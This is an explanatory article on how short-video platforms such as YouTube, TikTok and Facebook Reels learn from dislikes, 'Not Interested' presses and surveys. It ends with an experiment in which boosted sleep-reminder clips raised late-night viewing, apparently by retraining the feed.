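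YouTube said it retired the dislike button on Shorts in June 2026 because viewers had used it to mean anything from "poor audio quality" to "not my cup of tea". Shorts now relies on "Not Interested" and "Don't recommend this channel". Another problem with the old button, according to Tubefilter (2026), was that female creators received a disproportionate number of dislikes.

The new arrangement separates complaints about a creator from other complaints, but "Not Interested" still covers objections to the topic or quality as well as passing boredom. The option may also be harder to find. The previous December, Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025) described a test in which YouTube merged the two negative buttons and moved the combined option behind a three-dot menu.

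Viewers' reactions are even harder to interpret when they don't press a button, because the app then has no explicit record of any irritation. Axios' *Clean your feed* (2026) warns TikTok users that "hate-watching" rage-bait or health misinformation signals to the app that they want more of it.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube

The largest independent test of such buttons took place on ordinary YouTube, before most research on short-video feeds. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) describes the experiment, which was run by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to groups. For all but one group, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, sent "Not interested", sent "Don't recommend channel", removed the video from the person's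 watch history, or did nothing, as a placebo.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 participants from December 2021 to June 2022. Of these, 6,147 rejected at least one video, and they rejected 30,314 in total. Mozilla counted a later YouTube recommendation as "bad" if it resembled a video the same person had rejected. Twenty-four research assistants from Exeter University judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model estimated it for the rest of the roughly 163 million pairs.

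"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, according to Mozilla's public summary, *Does this button work?* Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Tubefilter (2022) gives the underlying rates of bad recommendations: 39% with the placebo, 35% with a dislike or "Not interested", 28% with removal from the history and 22% with "Don't recommend channel". It describes the 39% as a share of participants, but Mozilla measured a share of video pairs. Those pairs also had a high risk of being similar, so the result does not mean that 39% of YouTube's recommendations were unwanted.

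YouTube objected to the standard Mozilla used. In a reply quoted by 9to5Google, it said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to how Mozilla judged similarity. Someone who rejects an election video because of its presenter may welcome other election videos, yet Mozilla could count each of them as a failure. Mozilla conceded that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic permanently, and that people's later viewing may have justified some of the recommendations.

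The objection doesn't apply to everything Mozilla found. One participant removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of medical stories with nearly identical titles, and eventually the cookie-dough video again. Mozilla asks YouTube to label each button with its result, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic".

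### Forty presses instead of five

A second study of YouTube, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), came to almost the opposite conclusion about "Not interested". It used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched up to 30 minutes of each of 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then tried 40 times to remove the topic from its recommendations using a single method. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations before and after.

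| Control | Bad recommendations prevented, Ricks and McCrosky | Change in the topic's share of the homepage, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | −49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% |
| Dislike a watched video | 12% | −45% |
| Not interested | 11% | −88% |
| No action | – | +32% |

How often the buttons were pressed probably explains much of the gap. Mozilla's participants who rejected anything did so about five times on average, on any subject, and otherwise used YouTube normally. The automated accounts kept rejecting one topic and watched nothing else in between. Liu and colleagues also point out that Mozilla's volunteers could use YouTube's own buttons alongside the added one. If people in the placebo group did this, their recommendations would have improved too, making every control look less effective than it was.

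In the automated test, each percentage for a topic and method rests on only five accounts and 50 recommendations. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays. Together, the studies suggest that "Not interested" works on YouTube's homepage for unusually persistent users, but that pressing it a few times does little.

### Teaching the model what not to recommend

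Part of the reason may be how companies train the retrieval step, which narrows the pool of videos before ranking. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023), a paper by engineers at Google, describes the problem. Retrieval models usually learn only to predict which videos a user will react to positively. They may receive past dislikes as input, but they are not trained to avoid videos the user dislikes, so later steps have to do this.

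The engineers added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −Σ r × log(p) − Σ w × log(1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability of recommending a particular video to a particular user. The sum with r covers videos that got a positive reaction, and it shrinks as p rises. The sum with w covers videos the user disliked or skipped, and it shrinks as p falls. The weights r and w set how much each example counts.

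One dislike could upset the training if we kept only the sum with log(p) and gave disliked videos a negative weight, although that would be simpler. The slope of log(p) is 1/p, which is 10,000 for a video with a probability of 0.0001, while the slope of log(1 − p) at that point is only about 1 in size. Kuaishou's engineers limited the influence of negative examples in OneRec-V2 to avoid much the same problem.

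Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations to measure how strongly the model responds to a dislike. In each one, a simulated user went through 49 recommended items at random, then watched the fiftieth for a long time. Each simulation had two versions, identical except that in one the user also disliked the fiftieth item, so any difference in the next recommendations came from the dislike. A model that ignored dislikes showed no difference. When the model received dislikes only as information, recommendations from the same creator fell by 22.8%. When it was also trained with the new loss, they fell by 64.1%, and recommendations of similar content fell by 60.8%.

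The effect on real users was much smaller than in the simulation. Google tested the model on an unnamed short-form platform with billions of users. Dislikes on the homepage fell by 2.44%, and repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. In the full-screen feed, they fell by 1.10% and 7.10%. The simulation covered only the retrieval model, whereas later steps in the live product were already acting on dislikes. Repeated dislikes presumably fell more because a better response to a first dislike can't prevent that first one.

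According to Google's models of how users feel about what they watch, satisfied viewing did not change and unsatisfied viewing fell by only 0.35%. Using skips, which are far more common than dislikes, as negative examples raised the company's measure of enjoyment by 0.40% and the number of people active for at least an hour a day by 0.61%. A feed that learns better from what users reject can therefore also keep them watching for longer. The experiment did not measure whether the extra time was good for them.

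In *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that classifies the reasons for negative feedback. When a company deployed it, quick skips fell by 9.4% and average watch time rose by 6.2%.

### TikTok and Instagram

TikTok's "Not Interested" button is hard to study from outside because the viewing history that users can download leaves out their presses of it (iPhone in Canada, *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing*, 2025). Kaplan, Patel and colleagues got around this in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) by using automated accounts on the mobile app. They trained an account on one topic, then copied its viewing history to new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point.

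In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them within two seconds, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", which is about what a new user would see. The researchers then ran 15 trials, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, pressing the button reduced the topic's share of the feed more than skipping did, and in the other five there was no significant difference. The accounts watched the video before pressing the button, so the button outweighed the watch time.

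After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The topic came back in 11 of 15 trials for accounts that had skipped, and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had pressed the button. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reports that rejected topics may return within minutes once a user stops pressing the button. But the accounts had also resumed watching, so the experiment does not show that the effect fades by itself, which is what the European Commission has alleged. The topic's return may suit someone who has changed her mind about cooking, but for someone trying to give up betting, one lapse could undo the effect of many presses.

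Skipping is also less effective for some topics than for others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) reports a Washington Post analysis of the histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users. On average, it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, but 2.2 for one about mental health. The Post compared the 50 videos before each view with the 50 after it, so changes in people's own interests may account for some of the difference. TikTok called the method incomplete. One user with obsessive compulsive disorder said that clicking "not interested" no longer seemed to work for videos about her symptoms.

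Evidence on Reels is thinner. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found no audits of Instagram or YouTube Shorts in earlier research. Later that year, the campaign group Fairplay tested Instagram's accounts for teenagers and reported in *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) that "not interested" did not significantly alter the type of content Instagram recommended. Meta promises in *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* that Facebook's recommendation engine will respond to "Not Interested", but gives no figure for how much.

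### Do few dislikes mean contented users?

In the Kuaishou data, people disliked only 0.048% of the videos they saw. It is tempting to conclude that they were content with nearly all the others. But the dislike rate is the product of two numbers:

dislikes per view = share of views that are unwanted × share of unwanted views that lead to a press

If people press the dislike button for one unwanted video in ten, a dislike rate of 0.048% means that 0.48% of views were unwanted. If they press it for one in a thousand, the same rate means that 48% were. The dislike rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether almost everyone enjoys a feed or it annoys people half the time.

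Research suggests that the second number is low. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, weighted to represent adult YouTube users in the United States, 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, but of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, only 38% had used it to get rid of them. Even among Mozilla's volunteers, who had installed a tool for rejecting videos, only about a third of those with the button ever pressed it. On Kuaishou, *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that about 29% of users gave negative feedback on at least one video, although the average user watched 7,417 videos. The lack of negative feedback from the other 71% would indicate approval only if they had been content with thousands of videos in a row.

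People may also stop pressing a button that seems to do nothing, and the most dissatisfied may leave the app. Either would lower the dislike rate without improving the feed. Moving the button into a menu would also lower the rate, so comparing dislike rates between apps, or before and after a redesign, is nearly useless.

Dislikes are more informative in an A/B test such as Google's. Both groups had the same buttons in the same places, so the 2.44% drop in dislikes probably reflects fewer unwanted videos. But it doesn't show how many unwanted videos remained. To find out, a company would have to ask people about videos they had watched without reacting. Fairplay wants regulators to demand a similar figure from Meta, namely how many of the teenagers who say in a survey that they had a harmful experience on the app ever managed to submit a report.

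## Facebook Reels: adding survey answers to the ranking

Facebook asks people about videos they watched without reacting. Each day it picks some viewing sessions at random and shows one question after a video: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. In January 2026 Meta explained how it uses the answers to rank Reels, with a model it calls the User True Interest Survey (UTIS).

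YouTube began doing something similar in 2017. It had added watch time to its ranking in 2012 because people were clicking on videos that turned out not to be what they wanted, and it accepted an immediate 20% drop in views. But watch time didn't show how much people liked a video. In late 2017, Arab News quoted the YouTube engineer Jim McFadden on a speech by the writer David Foster Wallace that had impressed him: "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". By then, YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "one of the worst" or something in between.

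By 2021 YouTube was asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted only the time people spent on videos they gave four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and it trained a model to predict the ratings of everyone it hadn't asked. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes work at Google on using predicted satisfaction as a reward in reinforcement learning.

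### From thousands of answers to every video

Meta collects thousands of answers a day, very few for an app with billions of users. The people who answer are not typical, so Meta gives some answers more weight. Suppose heavy users answer 10% of the surveys they see and occasional users answer 2%. Each occasional user's answer would then count five times as much as a heavy user's. This works if the occasional users who answer feel much the same as those who ignore the question. If the most bored people ignore it, the weighting can't correct for that unless their boredom shows up in the data Meta uses to set the weights.

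Meta then reduces the five-point scale to two values, match or no match, and trains a small model to predict which one a viewer would choose. Its inputs are mostly the main ranking model's existing predictions, plus some information about the user and the video. A few thousand answers a day would probably be too few to train a large network from scratch, but a small model can learn from them how the existing predictions relate to interest.

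For the family quarrel that the woman on the train watched twice, the main model might predict a long watch time, a low chance of a like and a raised chance of "Show less". With hand-set weights, the long predicted watch time could still put the clip first. UTIS can learn from other people's survey answers that this combination often means a poor match. In effect, Meta is fitting a second set of weights to those answers. But UTIS will have difficulty distinguishing two videos with the same predicted reactions, even if one would delight its viewer and the other would leave its viewer feeling she had wasted her time.

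Meta uses the UTIS score at two points. In the final ranking, the score is an extra input to the value formula, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In retrieval, Meta uses the score to reorder the interests in each user's profile and to train the models that pick candidates. Using it in retrieval matters because the value formula can't boost a video that retrieval has left out.

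### What the 48.3% measured

Meta compared UTIS with its earlier method of inferring people's interests, which sorted content into predefined clusters and applied simple rules to a person's past engagement with each cluster. Mengxi Lv and colleagues at Meta say that such rules easily fall into the ranking's feedback loop. The abstract of their underlying paper appears on the *Wednesday Poster Session* page of RecSys 2025, a conference on recommender systems.

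The first three rows below are Meta's figures, and the last two are calculated from them. Precision is the share of videos labelled a match that viewers also rated as a match. Recall is the share of the viewers' matches that the method found, and accuracy is the share of all labels that were right.

| | Earlier rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
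| Matches found per 1,000 rated videos | 178 | 260 |
| Videos wrongly labelled a match per 1,000 | 191 | 151 |

The calculation starts from m, the share of rated videos that were matches, which Meta did not publish. The earlier rules missed matches amounting to 0.546m of the rated videos and wrongly labelled another 0.454m × (1 ÷ 0.483 − 1), or 0.486m, as matches. These errors add up to the 40.5% of labels that were wrong, so m is about 39%. The UTIS column gives the same answer, which suggests that Meta calculated all six figures on the same kind of data.

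If so, the earlier rules were slightly less accurate than labelling every video "no match", which would have been right 61% of the time.

Social Media Today mixed two measures when it reported that Meta's recommendation systems had achieved only "48.3% alignment with true user interests" before the surveys and more than 70% afterwards. The 48.3% is precision, while the only figure above 70% is accuracy. Precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. The 48.3% also describes only the rules for guessing interests, whereas the whole feed also used watch time, likes and many other predictions. The 39% comes closer to describing what viewers thought of their videos, but it depends on where Meta drew the line between match and no match, which it hasn't disclosed, and on how it chose the test data.

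### The test on ten million people

Meta then ran A/B tests on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules ("integrity violations") fell by 0.34%. If about 39% of ratings were high initially, a relative rise of 5.4% would bring them to about 41%, or two more well-matched videos per hundred.

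One would expect better ratings from a model trained to predict answers to the same question. The rise in engagement is more informative, because a feed that showed people what they said they wanted could have lost some of their attention. Meta doesn't define "total engagement", give a separate figure for watch time, or report the tests' length or margins of error. Every use of UTIS that it describes improved "tier 0" retention, apparently its most important class of retention metric, but it doesn't say by how much.

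### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another group at Meta, published more detail about a different question in *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper. They asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", and compared this question with two others, about whether the video was worth their time and whether it matched their interests. The interest question used the same wording as UTIS.

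The researchers collected between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each question in 18 countries, in December 2024 and January 2025. The surveys appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped. The researchers tried to predict who would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal amount of video. Their basic model used 28 days of each person's history, that day's activity, reactions to the video, and information about the video and the person. They then added the survey answers to this model, one question at a time.

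| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Will return for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. This seems to conflict with Meta's claim that UTIS raised retention using answers to the interest question. Both results can be true, because one video's rating may barely help predict whether a particular person will open the app tomorrow, while improving the match of hundreds of videos could still bring more people back.

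The success of the question about returning is also hard to interpret, because the answers could predict retention by revealing people's plans, even if the video had no effect on those plans. Someone who opens the app every morning has good reason to answer "likely" after a mediocre clip, and someone about to delete it will answer "unlikely" however good the clip was. It would take a live test to find out whether showing more of the videos that get "likely" answers brings anyone back.

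For that test, the researchers trained a simple model to predict the answer for any user and video, which gives a probability p. They left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse. They then adjusted each video's ranking score:

- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

With this rule, a video at 0.10 loses 3.5 times as much as one at 0.30, while videos at 0.77 and 0.99 get the same bonus. The researchers set the upper limit so that about 80% of the boosted videos would get a "likely" answer. They accepted a lower standard of 60% for demotions, so the rule will push down many videos that people would have come back for.

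The live test lasted 14 days. The paper reports the changes in percentage points, but the number of sessions per user is not a percentage, so the figures make sense only as relative changes.

| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| All negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
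| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The effect on retention, measured by sessions, was tiny. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time in about 11 months, though the margin of error means it could be anywhere from six months to seven years. Such an effect can still matter to a company with billions of users. The changes in what people rejected were larger. The drop in "Not interested" is about the size of the 2.44% drop in dislikes that Google achieved by training directly on dislikes. The paper's table, which lists only statistically significant changes, does not include watch time.

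In the first version of their paper, posted in October 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues (2025) presented the survey question as a way to capture long-term intentions. The final version still has "Long-Term User Value" in its title, but they now say that a next-day prediction and a 14-day test don't establish any longer-run value to users.

### Can satisfaction and engagement rise together?

Both of Meta's experiments suggest that engagement and survey answers can improve together, much as a better method at Kuaishou increased watch time and reduced dislikes. How much they can improve together depends on how strongly the company acts on the answers, as Facebook found in 2020 when it tested a survey on its news feed.

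*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the test. Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict the "bad" answers and demoted posts that scored highly. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly, which left more objectionable posts in the feed but didn't reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved that version.

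This is the clearest public evidence that a company uses a survey signal only to the extent that it doesn't hurt retention. A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that no change to the news feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent" and that the newspaper's sources had no power to make such decisions. Because of the word "solely", his reply does not rule out Roose and colleagues' account. The comparison with Reels is imperfect, because people can enjoy a post that they consider bad for the world.

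Retention is also a stated aim of the newer work. Lv and colleagues want people to feel that "this app knows me!" and expect this feeling to lead to long-term retention. Bakhshi and colleagues included the wish to return in their survey question.

Companies can also choose which survey questions to use in ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual items in their ranking. Several platforms said that at least one of their models of survey answers was associated with long-term retention, but that others were not. If a company tries several questions and keeps the ones that raise retention, the surveys it keeps will show satisfaction and engagement rising together. Meta's results are therefore good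 evidence that the two can rise together, but weak evidence of how often they do.

But retention can also be measured over longer than two weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. Facebook kept a group of users whose feed had fewer rules against low-quality posts. They were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. A company that judged every change by its first 14 days could easily reject some that would have helped both its users and itself.

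### What people can and can't tell a survey

The best argument for surveys is that watching a video is poor evidence of interest in it. *CLEAR* (2026) showed users the interests that a recommender had inferred about them. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without personal interest, and 29% had been only temporary. Surveys also reach people who never press like or dislike. A small group of users gives most of the likes and dislikes, some of them strategically, whereas the company chooses whom to survey at random.

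Survey answers are hard to predict. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters. "Worth your time" was such a low bar that it barely separated good videos from very good ones. Companies can ask about bad experiences instead, as the platform in *USM* (2024) did. After that platform launched a ranking model based on its survey, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

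Perfectly predicting whether a video matches someone's interests would not show whether it is good for her. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are fine for many people but may harm someone with an eating disorder. Such a person could truthfully give a diet video the top rating, and UTIS would then boost similar videos in the ranking and move dieting up her interest profile, so retrieval would find more of them. The fall in integrity violations offers her little protection, because ordinary diet videos don't break any rules.

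This can happen even if she is neither confused nor dishonest, because Meta asks about her interests and dieting is one of them. Asking whether she wants more such videos might not help either, if what she wants in the moment conflicts with what she wants for herself. Economists study this problem as inconsistent preferences. The question also covers one video at a time, so her answers leave out the sleep she may lose by watching a long run of videos that match her interests.

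YouTube had a similar problem early on. Its vice president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, conceded in 2017 that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things", including videos claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. YouTube later had human evaluators assess the quality of information in videos and channels, and let their judgements override satisfaction. This works for false claims, which evaluators can check without knowing who is watching, but the harm in a diet video depends on the viewer and on how many she has already seen. In a 2021 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite, YouTube's researchers changed the recommender to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it. An average survey score could easily hide the problem in such a small group.

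## The sleep reminder that raised late-night viewing

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night viewing, which surveys about single videos don't measure. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it slightly boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. During the campaign, users who received the boost used the app 14.75% more in those hours than a comparison group did, and 2.18% more overall. Their late-night use was still higher eight weeks after the boost ended.

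The researchers who analysed the experiment in 2026 worked with the company but do not name it. They argue that people's reactions to the reminders retrained the recommender, which then served a feed that was harder to leave. There is strong evidence that viewing rose, but weaker evidence for their explanation.

### One boosted video per person

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. On a typical day, it recommends about 400 videos to a user, who watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends about 1.8 hours in the app. For the campaign, 28 actors, singers, comedians and other celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long. Their follower counts ranged from about 100,000 to more than 10 million.

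The reminders had to compete for a place in the feed like any other video. The platform changed only their score:

score = usual score + b

It added the constant b only for people in the boosted group, between 1 and 5 a.m., until they had received one reminder. It kept the size of b secret. Over the eight days of the campaign, from 29 April to 6 May, the boost could therefore place at most one video among the roughly 3,200 that the feed recommended to a typical user.

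The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the boosted group and 90% to the comparison group. The researchers then drew 100,000 people from each group, all active on the first day, and followed them through the campaign week and the eight weeks after it. The two samples had used the app almost equally in the week before the campaign. In the boosted group, 18.48% of people received at least one reminder, compared with 2.26% of the comparison group, who could still be shown reminders based on their ordinary scores.

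### Eight more weeks of later nights

The table shows how much more the boosted group used the app than the comparison group.

| Week | Late-night use | All use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 2 | +6.14% | +0.80% |
| 3 | +6.02% | +0.97% |
| 4 | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 5 | +4.41% | +0.94% |
| 6 | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 7 | +4.15% | not significant |
| 8 | +3.60% | not significant |

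The campaign figures differ slightly from the headline ones, which the researchers calculated from daily data. The weekly figures give a more reliable measure of uncertainty, because the daily analysis treats one person's eight days as data from eight unrelated people. In the weekly figures, the 95% interval for the campaign's effect is 12.0% to 15.6% for late-night use and 1.2% to 2.9% for all use. The effects on late-night use are clear in every week, but the later effects on all use are borderline.

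A 2% rise on 1.8 hours is about two minutes a day, averaged over the whole group, most of whom never saw a reminder. If the boost affected only the people it reached, the effect on them must have been about six times as large. The researchers estimate that these people used the app 13.5% more overall and 92.85% more late at night.

The second figure probably overstates the effect. It compares the extra viewing with the average user's late-night use, but about a third of the sample never opened the app at night during the campaign. Compared with the average for people who did, the rise is about 60%, and it would be smaller still if the reminders mostly reached heavy night users. Even so, this is a large response to one short clip telling people to go to bed.

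### How a reminder could retrain a feed

Suppose the woman on the train is still scrolling at 1.30 a.m. The feed has rarely shown her celebrity videos, so the app has little data on how she reacts to them. It predicts that she won't be very interested, ranks them low, and so gets little further evidence about whether the prediction was right.

The boost interrupts this loop by putting a singer's reminder in her feed. She likes the singer and watches to the end, and her reaction becomes training data that counts as a reason to recommend similar videos. After its next model update, the platform predicts more interest in celebrities and related subjects, both for her and for people with similar histories. The boost has ended by then, but her new feed holds her attention better than the old one did, and she stays up later.

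The researchers call this forced exploration. Exploration means showing people videos without knowing how they will react, in order to learn from their reactions. Recommenders often do too little of it, because an unfamiliar video usually has a lower predicted score than a familiar one.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) offers some independent support from a video platform with billions of users. Its engineers used a language model to suggest new interests for each person alongside established ones. Videos retrieved for the new interests got 40.91% fewer impressions, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. This fits the idea that the ranking undervalued unfamiliar videos. But the ranking had filtered them more strictly, so those that got through may have been unusually good.

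Without such interruptions, a feed may keep narrowing. In simulations reported in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each person's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested, as the systems kept learning from choices they had influenced.

### The inaction zone

The feed showed some celebrity videos before the campaign, but the platform hadn't learned from them. The researchers attribute this to the work involved in changing a recommendation policy, such as retraining, engineering and getting internal approval. In their model, a platform changes its policy only if new evidence moves its estimate of people's tastes far enough to justify that work. The "inaction zone" is their term for the range of estimates too close to the old one to cause a change.

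The model can be written in two lines:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true preference

change the feed only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than Δ

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the amount of information in people's latest reactions, and Δ is the width of the inaction zone on either side of the old estimate.

In an invented example, a group of similar users has a feed that is 2% celebrity videos, but they would watch the most if it were 10%. Here Δ is 3 percentage points, and the old estimate carries as much weight as 300 informative reactions.

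- An ordinary week adds 100 reactions, so ω is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. The estimate rises to 4%. That is a change of only 2 points, so the feed stays at 2%.
- The campaign week adds 300 reactions, so ω is 300 ÷ 600, or 0.5. The estimate rises to 6%. That is a change of 4 points, so the feed moves to 6% and stays there after the boost ends.

The example also shows a weakness in the model, which covers only one round of learning. If the system kept its evidence, a second ordinary week would bring the total to 200 new reactions and ω to 0.4. The estimate would reach 5.2%, outside the inaction zone, and the feed would change without any campaign. The groups would therefore stay different only if ordinary reactions carried very little information or the system forgot them. The model may fit better if the comparison group's feeds gradually learn the same thing, which could help explain why the effect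 on all use had faded by the seventh week.

The researchers present the cost of updating as a simplification, and they did not measure an inaction zone in the platform's software. Some delay between reactions and recommendations is still plausible, because the platform updates its models in batches and *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok's recommendations did not reflect what users had just done.

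### Was it the feed or the celebrities?

A favourite singer's appearance might have raised viewing without any retraining, because the clip was a novelty or because it made the app more appealing. The researchers looked for evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

They first compared people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Nearly equal shares of the two groups saw a reminder (1.87% and 1.78%), and the groups' use of the app did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the boost caused the rise, but it does not show how.

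The changes in the feed are more informative. The researchers compared 38 categories of video, and the categories that celebrity fans had tended to see before the campaign generally gained a larger share of recommendations. The table gives relative changes, so the 3.85% rise for games means their share of the feed went from 3.92% to about 4.07%.

| Category | Campaign week | Weeks 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
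| Games | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime and comics | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Cars | −1.47% | −1.79% |
| Books | −2.42% | −2.41% |

The boosted clips were too few to produce this directly. During the campaign, the feed recommended roughly three more celebrity videos to the average person in the boosted group, but the boost itself accounted for about 0.16 of a video. A short-lived novelty effect also would not explain why the mix stayed different for weeks.

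But games gained far more than celebrity videos, with about three extra games videos for every extra celebrity one. If the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained the most. Time of day may also explain the change. The platform's scores take account of the hour, and people may get more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at noon. If the boosted group stayed up later, its feed over the whole day would change even if the system had learned nothing new. Something else, such as habit, would then have to keep people up. The researchers argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed, but their shares cover whole days, so they can't settle the point.

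They also separated what the feed offered from how people responded:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

The share played rose in nearly every category. The researchers found no significant tendency for it to rise most for celebrities and related subjects, as it should have if the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities. They infer that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They concede that they can't fully exclude a general increase in willingness to watch, which would have produced much the same pattern. Their best evidence against it is that people did not watch more live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control.

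The last test, of differences by prior exposure, provides the weakest evidence. The researchers expected the largest effect among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the system's predictions would be least certain for them. Of the five groups they compared, the second and third most exposed saw the share of celebrity videos rise by 1.13% and 1.71%. The share rose by 0.62% in the two least exposed groups and barely changed in the most exposed group. This fits the prediction, but none of the differences from the most exposed group is statistically significant.

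A more direct test would have randomly selected which users' reactions to the reminders entered the training data. If retraining caused the lasting effect, the effect should have been much smaller for users whose reactions the platform left out. Another group could have seen clips of the same celebrities talking about something other than sleep, to test whether the sleep message mattered.

### What short A/B tests miss

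An ordinary one-week A/B test would have detected the rise in late-night viewing, but it would have been too short to show whether the rise continued after the reminders stopped. A company that measured only how many people watched the clips could have called the campaign a success.

Other short tests can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023), a post by the company's data scientists that survives as a quotation on a personal blog, describes a year-long experiment in which Facebook sent some people only a few notifications. They used Facebook less at first, but their use slowly recovered, and after a year it was higher than with the usual number of notifications. The quoted passage gives no figures, but it agrees with the YouTube test in which demoting tabloid-style videos reduced watch time only at first.

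Exploration is especially easy to misjudge because its drawbacks appear before its benefits. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that regular A/B tests of exploration often show a neutral or even negative effect on engagement. People in the test group see some videos they don't care for, while the videos that turn out well become available to everyone, including the comparison group. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users between the groups, on a short-video platform serving billions of people. Reserving places for new and little-watched videos raised the number that later passed 100 positive reactions in a week by 119.4%, and the number that passed 10 million in three months by 53.8%.

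The groups in an A/B test usually share training data too, so one group's reactions can change the other's feed. Google once boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found that people in the other countries also watched more recent content, particularly where their tastes overlapped with those in the boosted countries. This was a before-and-after correlation, which they acknowledge is not fully rigorous evidence.

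In the sleep experiment, such leakage would have shifted the comparison group in the same direction as the boosted group, so the researchers regard their estimates as lower bounds. They expect the leakage was small because only 10% of users were in the boosted group.

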